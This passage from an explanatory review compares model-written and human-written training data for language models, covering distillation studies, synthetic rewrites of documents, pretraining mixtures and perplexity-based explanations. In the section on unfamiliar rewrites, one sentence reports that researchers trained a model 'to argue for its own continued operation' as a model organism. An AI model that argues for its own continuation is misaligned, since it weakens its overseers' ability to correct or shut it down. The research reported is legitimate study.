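The student was right in 19.3% of its attempts after training on the teacher's 50 solutions, and in 5.5% after training on the human solutions. The researchers then revised the human solutions three times. They first added headings for false starts and new approaches, then added simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. The student scored 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5% after training on these versions.

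As with the smaller students, training on human-written data achieved about as much as prompting. Without further training, the student scored 5.4% with 20 of the teacher's solutions in its prompt, and the student trained on the first human version scored 5.5%. But when the researchers took the most common answer from the latter's 64 attempts, it solved 15.2% of the problems, so it could often find the right answer but not reliably. The student trained on the teacher's solutions solved 33.6% this way.

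Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions worked less well because many people with different styles wrote them. Having another model edit the final human version raised the score from 4.5% to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to have one person write all 50 solutions.

The teacher's solutions remained useful training data despite changes that could have made them worse. Removing phrases such as "but wait" left the score at 18.7%. Training on 50 solutions with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, as did using only 10 problems with five solutions each.

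The comparison may have favoured the teacher in two ways. QwQ made 512 attempts at each problem, and the researchers chose a correct one of suitable length. They also used the same training settings for every dataset, which may have suited the teacher's text better. Neither advantage seems likely to explain the 14-point gap, but both would be easy to remove.

### Where human-written data does better

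Human-written data does better on some other tasks. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about a text. They replaced varying shares of the human-written examples with examples written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total number fixed, and trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture. On all eight datasets, Llama performed worse when trained only on model-written data than when trained on the same amount of human-written data.

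On most datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with model-written ones barely hurt the student's performance, but replacing the last 10% hurt it a lot. In sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human-written ones reliably improved the student.

Ashok and May also calculated a data equivalent, this time of human-written examples in model-written ones. They fitted a curve to the scores $y$ of students trained on $x$ model-written examples, then solved it for the score $y^*$ that a student reached with 200 human-written examples added:

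$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x \qquad x^* = \exp\Big(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\Big)$$

On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it took an average of 17,671 additional model-written examples to match the 200 human ones, or 88 for each human example. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the median was only 237. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about stories, the average was 281,951. Figures this large aren't meant literally, because when the curve is nearly flat, $a_1$ is small and a tiny improvement in the score corresponds to an enormous number of examples.

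This doesn't contradict the mathematics results, because people and the model didn't answer the same prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the claims and questions as well as the answers. Its questions were longer than the human ones and stayed closer to the wording of the source text. The answers to the human questions tended to come from the beginning of the text.

The test questions were human-written, so a few human training examples may mainly have taught the student what such questions are like. Ashok and May checked for this by training on some fact-checking datasets and testing on another, and more model-written data still lowered the score. The cause is therefore probably not a quirk of one dataset, though it could still be habits that human question writers share.

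Authentic human data also seems valuable in tutoring. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on transcripts drawn from 100,000 hours of one-on-one sessions at Polygence, a tutoring company, then tested them in conversations with simulated students. Human tutors averaged 72 words per turn, and their students did about 30% of the talking. Most off-the-shelf models used 150 to 300 words per turn, and the student did only 5% to 15% of the talking. Fine-tuning moved both models closer to the human tutors on all six measures, including how much information they got about a student's background.

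But Perczel and colleagues compared the trained models only with the untouched ones, so the study measures the gain from human-written data but does not measure the net gain. Several of the measures also reward talking like a human tutor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had cleaned up the transcripts. The paper also mentions that when Google collected tutoring conversations for its LearnLM model, contractors pretending to be students produced data too noisy to train on, and synthetic conversations worked better. Recordings of real lessons are evidently a very different source of human data from people paid to imitate them.

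### When the student doesn't copy the solutions

In all the mathematics experiments so far, the student learned to reproduce written solutions. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead. The student attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The dataset supplies only questions and final answers, so the wording of human solutions no longer matters.

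GPT-4o wrote the model-written questions and answers, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. Each trained student in this table learned from 500 examples, and the scores are percentages averaged over three runs:

| Test | Untouched | SFT, human-written | Reinforcement learning, human-written | Reinforcement learning, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 74.5 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH | 63.0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
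| LogiQA, logical reading comprehension | 42.5 | 44.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 53.0 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 61.9 |
| MedNLI, inferences from clinical notes | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.0 | 85.1 |

With reinforcement learning, human-written and model-written data did about equally well on mathematics and logic. On GSM8K, changing only the training method, from imitation to reinforcement learning, added 16.7 points with the same amount of human-written data, as much as Mistral's net gain from GPT-4's solutions. The student models and scores differ too much to compare the two gains directly, but the result suggests that imitating human solutions can be a poor way to use human data.

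Training on human-written data led to higher scores on both medical tests. The 2.9-point lead on MedNLI is slightly larger than the margin of error from the choice of test questions. The lead on MedQA is less convincing, because model-written data led to a score 1 point higher when 1,000 examples of each kind were used.

Selection also favored the model-written data. Guo and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of GPT-4o's questions and kept those that the student model could solve only some of the time, but drew the human-written questions at random. Without the difficulty adjustment, the model-written set did worse than the human-written one on all four tests where they tried this (89.1% versus 91.2% on GSM8K, for example). A developer could select human-written questions in the same way.

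### Would a stronger teacher change the result?

The teacher models in these studies, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma-2-27B, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o, all date from 2024 or earlier. A 2026 frontier model would make fewer mistakes and could solve problems that these models failed to solve, so the net gain from training on its data might be larger, especially on hard subjects.

The evidence on whether a stronger teacher helps is mixed. When Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the teacher with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model, the GSM8K score fell by only 1.9 points and most other scores hardly changed. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, even training the smallest Qwen student on solutions by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did not raise its MATH score above the 56% it reached with human solutions.

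The student may also be too small to benefit. Du and colleagues trained Qwen students with 7 and 14 billion parameters on QwQ's solutions, and neither improved the way the 32-billion-parameter student had. Small students could find a stronger teacher's reasoning even harder to learn from, so experiments with them might miss an advantage that would appear with larger ones.

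## What happens when the human-written side is a textbook or other document?

A textbook can contain the answer to every question on a test and still be poor training material, because it usually states a fact once, where the explanation calls for it, and readers must work out which questions the fact answers. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the human-written data consisted of solutions to problems like those in the test, so people had already done that work.

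Suppose a statistics textbook mentions on one page that John Tukey devised the box plot. Training on that page makes "the box plot" more probable after "John Tukey devised", but a test may ask who devised the box plot. Language models often fail to learn the reverse of a relation stated in the text, a problem called the reversal curse. Yang and colleagues add that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The web has that many for a popular fact, but not for a fact from an obscure book.

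A net gain over a document can come from facts the teacher model added, from restating the document's facts in many ways, or from turning those facts into answers. Cutting the document into question-answer pairs by a fixed rule tests only the third source.

### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Later studies build on an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who wanted their student model, Llama 3 8B, to answer questions about 265 articles and short books from memory. GPT-4 wrote the training text in two steps, a method they call EntiGraph. It first listed the important people, places and concepts in an article. It then received the article again with two or three items from the list and described how the article relates them. For a linear algebra textbook, the items might be "vector" and "linear space", and GPT-4 would explain that a vector is an element of a linear space. Repeating the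 second step for every pair of items and some groups of three produced about 350 tokens for each token in the original texts.

The test had 4,609 four-choice questions, each naming the title and author of the article. The student scored 39.49% before training and 56.22% after. This gain of 16.7 points has a margin of error of about 2 points if the questions are independent. They aren't quite independent, because each article has about 17 questions, but the gain would far exceed even a margin three times as large. Each doubling of the amount of text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points.

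Training on the original articles instead left the student below 39.49%, even with the best settings Yang and colleagues found (four passes, with a tenth of ordinary pretraining text mixed in). They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow sample of English may damage the student's general abilities, and that each fact appears in too few forms for the student to learn it. The score can't separate these two explanations, because the student may have learned some facts from the articles but lost more points by reasoning worse about the answer options.

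Simple rephrasing scaled poorly. Yang and colleagues repeatedly used three fixed prompts to produce easy, medium and hard versions of the articles. They stopped at 38 million tokens, when accuracy was clearly below EntiGraph's and rising more slowly.

### Unequal amounts of text

With these settings, the student was trained on about 175 times as many tokens of GPT-4's text as of the originals. The rephrasing result allows a comparison at equal size. If any large amount of model-written text about the articles were enough, the paraphrases should have worked equally well.

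In another variant, GPT-4 turned the articles into question-answer pairs. Training on 28 million tokens of these pairs raised accuracy about as much as training on 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text, so token count is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a dataset. The pairs had an advantage because they resembled the test. They were also expensive, at more than $5,000 for the 28 million tokens, because GPT-4 had to process a lot of text to produce each short batch.

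### What GPT-4 may have known already

GPT-4 answered 51.30% of the questions without seeing the articles, 11.8 points more than the original Llama. Yang and colleagues argue that distillation of GPT-4's own knowledge can't explain the whole result, because the trained Llama scored 4.9 points higher than GPT-4. That is correct, but such knowledge could still account for up to 11.8 of the 16.7 points Llama gained.

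The true share is probably much smaller. Some of GPT-4's advantage must have come from better guessing, which a student is unlikely to learn from descriptions of how characters and places are related. GPT-4 also had the article to work from when it wrote the text. Yang and colleagues checked part of the text for a few books and found no false statements, but this check would not catch correct details that GPT-4 had added from memory. Having the student write its own training text would be a cleaner test, which they left to future work.

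### Memory compared with looking things up

A model can also consult the documents during the test. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Llama without the extra training scored 60.35% this way, so training on GPT-4's text produced 80% of the gain that retrieval did. The trained Llama scored 62.60% when it also had the passages, a lead of 2.3 points that is barely larger than the margin of error.

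The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of Llama's remaining errors came from getting the wrong excerpt of that article or misunderstanding the right one. Training the student closed only 36% of the gap to GPT-4, which scored 86.09% with the whole article in its prompt.

Yang and colleagues also instruction-tuned both students and asked them to summarise the articles from memory. When asked for more detail, the student trained on the originals mostly added false claims. The student trained on EntiGraph text added more of the important points and only a few false claims. GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, which is a weakness. But it checked each claim against the article, so style probably mattered less than in a general quality rating.

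### How rearranged facts can raise a score

Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how training on text with no new facts can help a language model. A document contains $V$ entities and $S$ of the $V(V-1)$ possible relations from one entity to another. After training on the document, a student model that only memorises has learned exactly those $S$ relations.

In each round, the teacher picks two entities at random, $x$ and $y$, and searches for a chain of stated relations leading from $x$ to $y$. If there is one, it writes down how $x$ is related to every entity along the chain, including $y$. After $t$ rounds, the expected share of relations the student knows is

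$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\Big(S + \sum_{(i,j)} \big[1-(1-q_{ij})^t\big]\Big)$$

The sum runs over relations that follow from the document but aren't stated in it, and $q_{ij}$ is the chance that a given round produces the relation from $i$ to $j$.

Suppose a document about four entities contains the relations from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. These are three of the 12 possible relations, so a student trained on the document learns 25%. Three more follow from these (A to C, A to D and B to D). By the formula, the student would have learned about 43% after 12 rounds and 48% after 24, approaching a limit of 50%. The other six relations run backwards along the chain, and rewriting would never produce them.

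A curve of this general form fits the measured accuracies up to 455 million tokens. That is weak evidence for the explanation, because a curve with so many adjustable parameters could fit almost any score that rises quickly and then more slowly.

### When the student writes its own notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested whether a student needs a stronger model to write such text. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B, read a short passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and listed implications of its content. It then trained on the passage and the implications, and answered questions without seeing the passage. In a second design, a single training run covered 200 passages with 974 questions in total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

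| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the student's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the student's implications after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passages alone barely raised the student's score on the questions. Adding implications that the student wrote itself raised the score by 6.2 points in the first design and 8.8 in the second. Using implications from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, added another 6.6 points with one passage at a time. With 200 passages, the score was 1.6 points lower with GPT-4.1's implications than with the student's own, but that difference is well within the margin of error of about 4.4 points.

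For the last row, the student wrote five sets of implications for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained a copy of the student on each set, tested the copies, and reinforced the set that gave the best score. After two rounds, the student overtook GPT-4.1. But the method requires questions with known answers for the practice passages, so a developer who had only a textbook couldn't use it unchanged. The method also led the student to write more detailed implications. Simply asking for longer ones helped too, so some of the improvement may come from having more text.

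In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer to the original documents in one respect by training every student model for 20,000 steps, including the one trained only on the originals, repeatedly. Each method of rewriting the documents produced about 4 billion words.

In Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones. It then uses each one to produce training text. In one version, the model is also told what kind of test is coming and generates likely questions before choosing its study methods.

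The student was Llama 3.1 8B. One test had 3,449 obscure factual questions that Wikipedia articles can answer, and the other, FinanceBench, had questions about companies' financial disclosures. Scores are percentages:

| Student | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
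| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, test unknown | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, kind of test known | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Untouched, with the right document in its prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Training on the originals did help here, by 8.5 points on the Wikipedia questions, but the best Active Reading score was another 50 points higher. The student with that score did about as well without the article as a student with no extra training did with the article in its context. Over all the FinanceBench questions, many of which need reasoning as well as recall, giving the student the document still worked much better than relying on what it had learned in training.

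Tailoring the training text to the kind of test raised Active Reading's score by 3 points on the Wikipedia questions but lowered it on FinanceBench, so practice for the test explains little of its success. Using a stronger model to write the training text lowered the Wikipedia score, from 66.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 62.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

The untouched student scored only 7.4% on the questions, although the articles were hardly new to it. Lin and colleagues point out that every mainstream language model has seen Wikipedia's content several times in pretraining. A search of the pretraining data would have found the articles and given a misleading impression of what the student knew.

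Lin and colleagues later applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. They trained the same Llama model on this text mixed with ordinary pretraining data, and its score on the full set of factual questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.1%. No student received the same amount of training on the original articles, so we can't calculate a net gain for this larger run.

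### When there is plenty of human text

The student models described so far were pretrained before they were trained on a limited set of documents. Other researchers have made the comparison during pretraining, where the human-written data can be a large part of the web.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The training text was ordinary web pages, web pages reworded by a 7-billion-parameter model, textbook-style chapters written by the same model, or a mixture. Training on reworded pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But with larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of one-third reworded pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone.

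If the researchers had compared only the two unmixed conditions, they would have found no benefit from rewording. A developer who has model-written text can also train on the human-written text, so the mixture is often the more realistic comparison.

Models trained only on the textbook-style chapters did notably worse than models trained only on web pages. When the chapters made up a third of the training text, the models did better than those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds they stayed behind. The chapters were model-written, so their poor result is not evidence against human-written textbooks. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted other text, mostly human-written, rather than how well they answered questions. That could favour the web-trained models, just as predicting human translations favoured Kim and Rush's human-trained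 student.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared model-written text derived from a document collection against additional human-written text. They paired related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second document from the first. The model then wrote new documents, each based on a document drawn at random from the whole collection. The model had learned only from that collection, so no outside teacher model could have added knowledge.

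Three student models with 3 billion parameters each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first trained on the same 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. The second trained on that text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion tokens of derived text, and averaged 50.0%. The third trained on 200 billion different tokens of human text and averaged 53.2%. The derived text therefore closed 42% of the gap between repeated and fresh human text. The comparison keeps the amount of training equal but doesn't count the compute used to write the 75 billion derived tokens.

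The model-written text had a net gain of 2.3 points when compared with one collection of human text repeated many times, but a net loss of 3.2 points when compared with 20 times as much human text. A baseline of one textbook could mislead in the same way.

In *It's All Training* (2026), human text did much worse than SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens that models generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. SYNTH consists of questions, answers, reasoning and other exercises. A student model with about 600 million parameters trained on it in a single stage, without separate instruction training. Two otherwise identical students trained on human text, one making about 17 passes over English Wikipedia and the other just over one pass through a collection of educational PDFs.

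Neither of the models trained on human text could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then trained both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, which added 0.2% to the compute used. Both models still scored 16 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones.

The researchers conclude that the advantage doesn't come only from format. The open-ended results support this conclusion better than the multiple-choice ones. On MMLU, a four-choice exam across many subjects, the students trained on human text scored 24.0% and 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the test can't show whether they learned a little or nothing. SYNTH also includes multiple-choice exercises. A frontier model supplied examples for the models that generated SYNTH, so some of its advantage may come from that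 model's knowledge.

The student trained on Wikipedia did not lack information. Its training text was about 9 billion tokens long, while the passages used to generate SYNTH contained about 80 million.

### If the textbook teaches the student nothing

In the invented statistics experiment, training on textbook chapters raised the score from 46% to 47%, well within the margin of error, while training on the teacher's answers raised it to 62%. The teacher may not have supplied knowledge the book lacked, since training on a text can fail to raise scores even when the text contains the answers. Zweiger and colleagues got a similar null result from training on the same passages their questions were about. Yang and colleagues' Llama didn't benefit from training on the articles either, yet it gained 21 points when it could read excerpts from them.

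Lin and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each method's training text contained the answers to 100 of the Wikipedia questions. With enough text, every method covered most of the answers. The question-answer pairs covered the most, but students trained on them scored 18 points lower than students trained with Active Reading, so a student can fail to learn an answer that its training text contains.

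A null result therefore applies only to the training recipe tested, including the learning rate, the number of passes and any other text in the mix. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the Active Reading data, the score on the original questions fell substantially. Raising the learning rate and adding more ordinary pretraining text restored the score, with the same number of training steps on the articles the test was about. In one of the poor runs, the student was asked who won an award in 2010 and answered "geoffrey hinton", who had won it in a different year. The answer earned no credit, even though the student had learned something from the article.

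A simple check is to put the relevant page of the textbook in the untouched student's prompt. If its score in the statistics example rises from 46% to 70%, the book contains much of what the test requires, and the training failed to convey it. If the score stays at 46%, a stronger model should take the test before anyone concludes that the book lacks the information, because the student may have missed it. The stronger model should take the test both with and without the page, since it may already know the answers. The information is probably missing from the book only if the page doesn't help the stronger model either and that model had room to improve.

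Short practice in the test's answer format also matters, because without it a student trained on a textbook may fail the same way the students in *It's All Training* did.

The student can then rewrite the textbook and train on its own version. If this raises its score to 56%, the teacher's net gain over the textbook falls from 15 points to 6, although the book is the same and no stronger model helped. The original null result would still be correct for a developer who trained on the chapters as they were, but it would be a poor baseline for one who could rewrite them or let the model look things up.

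## Does the gain come from new knowledge or from text that is easier to learn from?

Suppose a student model fails counting problems until it trains on a teacher's worked solutions. Those solutions may have contained a formula the student had never learned. They may have contained only what human solutions contain, in wording that the student learns from more easily. Or the student may have known the formula already and only needed to see that it should write out its working. Any of these would raise the score, and a net gain doesn't distinguish between them, but they predict different results in other experiments:

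| Experiment | If the teacher added knowledge | If its text was easier to learn from | If training drew out existing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a weaker teacher | Smaller gain | Similar gain, or a larger one if its text is simpler | Similar gain, if its answers show the right approach |
| Let the student write the training text | Little gain | Gain from rewording human solutions | Gain from its own best answers |
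| Use very few examples | Small gain that grows with each new fact or method | Growing gain, but faster than with human text | Most of the gain at once |
| Let the untouched student try many times | It never solves many of the problems the trained student solves | No clear prediction | It sometimes solves most of them |

Text that is easier to learn from can raise a score only if it contains something worth learning or prompts something the student can already do. Its form affects how much the student gains from either.

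Only some of the results above clearly fit the table. Training Mistral on human GSM8K solutions that it had reworded in its own style recovered almost half of GPT-4's net gain, as one would expect if form matters. On common-sense questions, however, training Mistral on its own correct answers worked less well than training it on the human explanations.

### Answers that vary less

Translation researchers developed the ease-of-learning explanation for models that write all the words of a translation at once, so no word can depend on the choice of another. "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and such a model may mix the two and produce "Danke Dank". *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) proposed training on a teacher model's translations, because a teacher translates the phrase the same way every time. The teacher's translations were worse than the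 human ones but more consistent.

Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, measured this consistency. For each source word $x$ they calculated the entropy $H(y \mid x)$ of its translations $y$ in the dataset, then averaged over the vocabulary $V$:

$$C = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} H(y \mid x)$$

A word that always has the same translation has an entropy of zero, and a word with two equally common translations has an entropy of one bit. In one experiment, every English sentence came with human translations into German, Spanish and French, and nothing indicated which language to use. The complexity $C$ of this dataset was 3.67. A teacher trained on it produced translations with a complexity of 2.64. The human translations into each single language had higher complexities, ranging from 2.81 for Spanish to 3.12 for German.

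The most informative comparison kept the teacher the same and changed only how it chose its translations. When it searched for a highly probable translation of each English sentence, the dataset's complexity was 1.90 and the student scored 19.5 on BLEU. When it picked each word at random from its ten most probable candidates, the complexity was 2.41 and the student scored 14.6. By the researchers' measure, both datasets were about equally faithful to the human translations. Both drew on the same teacher's knowledge, so the 4.9-point difference probably comes from how much the translations varied. The same type of student scored 11.4 when trained on human translations.

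A better teacher could be worse for a weak student. Zhou and colleagues compared four teachers and found that the weakest student learned best from the second smallest, while stronger students did best with the largest. The second smallest teacher scored 25.6 and the largest 28.2. The larger teachers' translations were more varied. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) later found in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence* that less varied word choice and simpler changes in word order each helped students of this kind.

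Unlike these students, a modern language model chooses each word based on the words it has already generated, so it is unlikely to mix up two ways of saying thank you. However, Kim and Rush's students also generated one word at a time, and they still benefited from the teacher's translations.

### Familiar wording changes the student less

In modern language models, the argument is usually about perplexity. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

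$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The push on the score is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, about ten times as strong. A human solution with unfamiliar phrasing therefore produces many strong pushes unrelated to mathematics, and these may change parameters that the student's other abilities depend on.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training a student on its own outputs changed its parameters less than training it on rephrased answers or the datasets' original answers. This difference could explain why training on human-written algebra solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by 14.9 points. But the size of the change isn't the whole explanation, because students trained on high-perplexity data still did worse than those trained only on low-perplexity tokens when the researchers held the parameter changes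 to a similar size.

Text with very low perplexity also teaches the student almost nothing, because training barely changes a student that already gives every token a probability close to 1. Text that teaches the student a new fact has to include some tokens to which the student gives a low probability. By this reasoning, the best training text would be predictable except where it gives new information.

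### Self-aligned perplexity

Ordinary perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it scores one exact wording. A student may often give the same explanation in slightly different words, and the measure gives it no credit for that. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, define the familiarity of a candidate answer $\hat{y}$ as its average similarity $s$ to the answers $y$ that the student would write:

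$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y, \hat{y})\big]$$

They approximate this with what they call self-aligned perplexity. The student first answers a small sample of training questions. One of its answers then goes into the prompt as an example of style, and the researchers measure the perplexity of a candidate answer to a different question. In simplified form,

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{self}}(\hat{y}_i) = \text{PPL}(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, y_{i+1})$$

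where $x_i$ is the question and $y_{i+1}$ is the student's own answer to the next question in the sample. A candidate that departs from the student's usual style gets a higher value.

Ordinary perplexity and self-aligned perplexity can rank training data differently. Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's answers (1.96 compared with 2.09), while self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step ones (2.26 compared with 2.45).

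For each task, Ren, Chen and Liu chose one method of generating answers, using 50 examples from each method. Across three student models and a range of tasks, training on the chosen answers gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average over all the methods and 63.5% for the best single method. The choice mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On API-Bank, a test of using software tools, Qwen's score ranged from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on how the teachers wrote the answers.

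The teachers had the correct answers while writing, so differences in their knowledge should have mattered less than usual. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that form matters, although the methods could also differ in the quality of their reasoning. The average benefit was small, but nearly all the candidates were model-written, and human-written answers may be much less familiar to a student than the least familiar of these.

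### Unfamiliar text can teach more

If familiar text were simply better training material, a student model should learn most from text it has rewritten itself. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare when giving advice that involves animals. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial answers, and either GPT-4.1 or the student then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit.

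GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the concern for animals more strongly than the student's own rewrites did, but they also lowered the student's score more on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Training the student to argue for its own continued operation produced the same trade-off.

The damage didn't depend on how capable the rewriter was. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own rewrites did. De la Fuente and Conmy conclude that preserving ability depends on how close the rewrites are to the student's usual outputs.

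The stronger effect on the target trait is harder to explain. Unfamiliar text may cause larger changes in the student overall, both wanted and unwanted, or GPT-4.1 may have stated the reasons more forcefully than a model with 4 billion parameters could. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the rewriter controlled both content and style. The trade-off also may not apply to learning mathematics, since the target trait was a tendency in how the student responds.

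De la Fuente and Conmy also found a way to recover most of the lost GPQA score while keeping the trained behaviour. They trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers mixed with the student's own answers to unrelated prompts. Using Sonnet's answers to the same unrelated prompts did not recover the score. Researchers could use the same remedy when training on human-written text, since it requires no teacher. A student that would otherwise lose ability from training on human solutions might then keep it, which would shrink the net gain from model-written text.

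### Large gains from 920 examples

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, obtained large gains from fewer than 1,000 examples. An earlier version, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), describes the training set as 920 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, each with one solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers kept the wrong solutions, about 15% of the total. The student model, Qwen2.5-32B, had only been pretrained.

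The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three later competitions. Pass@8 is the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

| Test | Untouched, one attempt | Untouched, pass@8 | Trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 46.9 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 34.6 |

The student can't have learned much mathematics from such a small dataset, which suggests that training mostly drew out ability it already had. Its GPQA score also rose, from 34.9% to 60.0%, although the training set contained only competition mathematics. The student must therefore have learned a more general way of working, or at least of presenting answers.

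The pass@8 results seem to contradict this, because the trained student did better with one attempt than the untouched student did with eight. But on AIME 2024, the trained student wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer and the untouched student about 1,150, so the untouched student's eight attempts together were shorter than one of the trained student's.

Much of the extra text consisted of trying other approaches and checking for errors. Hu and colleagues tested how much the associated words mattered by preventing the trained student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still far above the original student's. The trained student sometimes wrote similar expressions of doubt in Chinese instead, so it had learned more than a set of English phrases.

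The study measures a gain from model-written data, but without a human-written baseline it can't show how much this gain exceeds what human-written data would have produced. The closest comparison is Du and colleagues' experiment with the same Qwen model, where 50 model-written solutions worked much better than 50 human-written ones.

### What the untouched student can already solve

Eight attempts are too few to show that a student lacks an ability. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

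$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.01$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 8% in eight attempts and 92% in 256. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) therefore used 256 attempts in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. If all 256 fail, one can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 1.2%.

Two studies found that distillation can raise pass@$k$ but explain the gain differently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The trained version had a higher pass@$k$ at every number of attempts, which the researchers attribute to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

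Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by training their own student only on a teacher's answers to questions that the student could already solve at least occasionally before training. Such answers should convey the teacher's way of reasoning but little new knowledge. This student became more accurate on single attempts, but its pass@$k$ did not meaningfully improve. It got better at the easier questions and worse at the hardest. A model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 of R1's answers improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that pass@$k$ rises only when the teacher adds knowledge. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's training set was probably also much larger and more varied. Kim and colleagues didn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of new knowledge.

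Another of their experiments shows that a student's own answers can fail to draw out its ability. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, solved 62.6% of the problems on a MATH test. The researchers also had a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 74.8%. They trained copies of the original student on correct answers from each:

| Source of the training answers | Test score (%) | Gain |
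|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 63.4 | +0.8 |
| Its reinforcement-learned version | 74.2 | +11.6 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning had the same pretraining as the student, and the only additional information it received was whether its answers to the training questions were right. It didn't solve more problems than the student when both had 256 attempts. Most of the 11.6-point gain therefore seems to come from ability the student already had. Yet training the student on its own correct answers added almost nothing, perhaps because many of them reached the right result through poor reasoning. A student's failure to improve from its own outputs is therefore only weak evidence that a teacher's answers contain knowledge the student lacks.

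### Measuring how quickly the student learns

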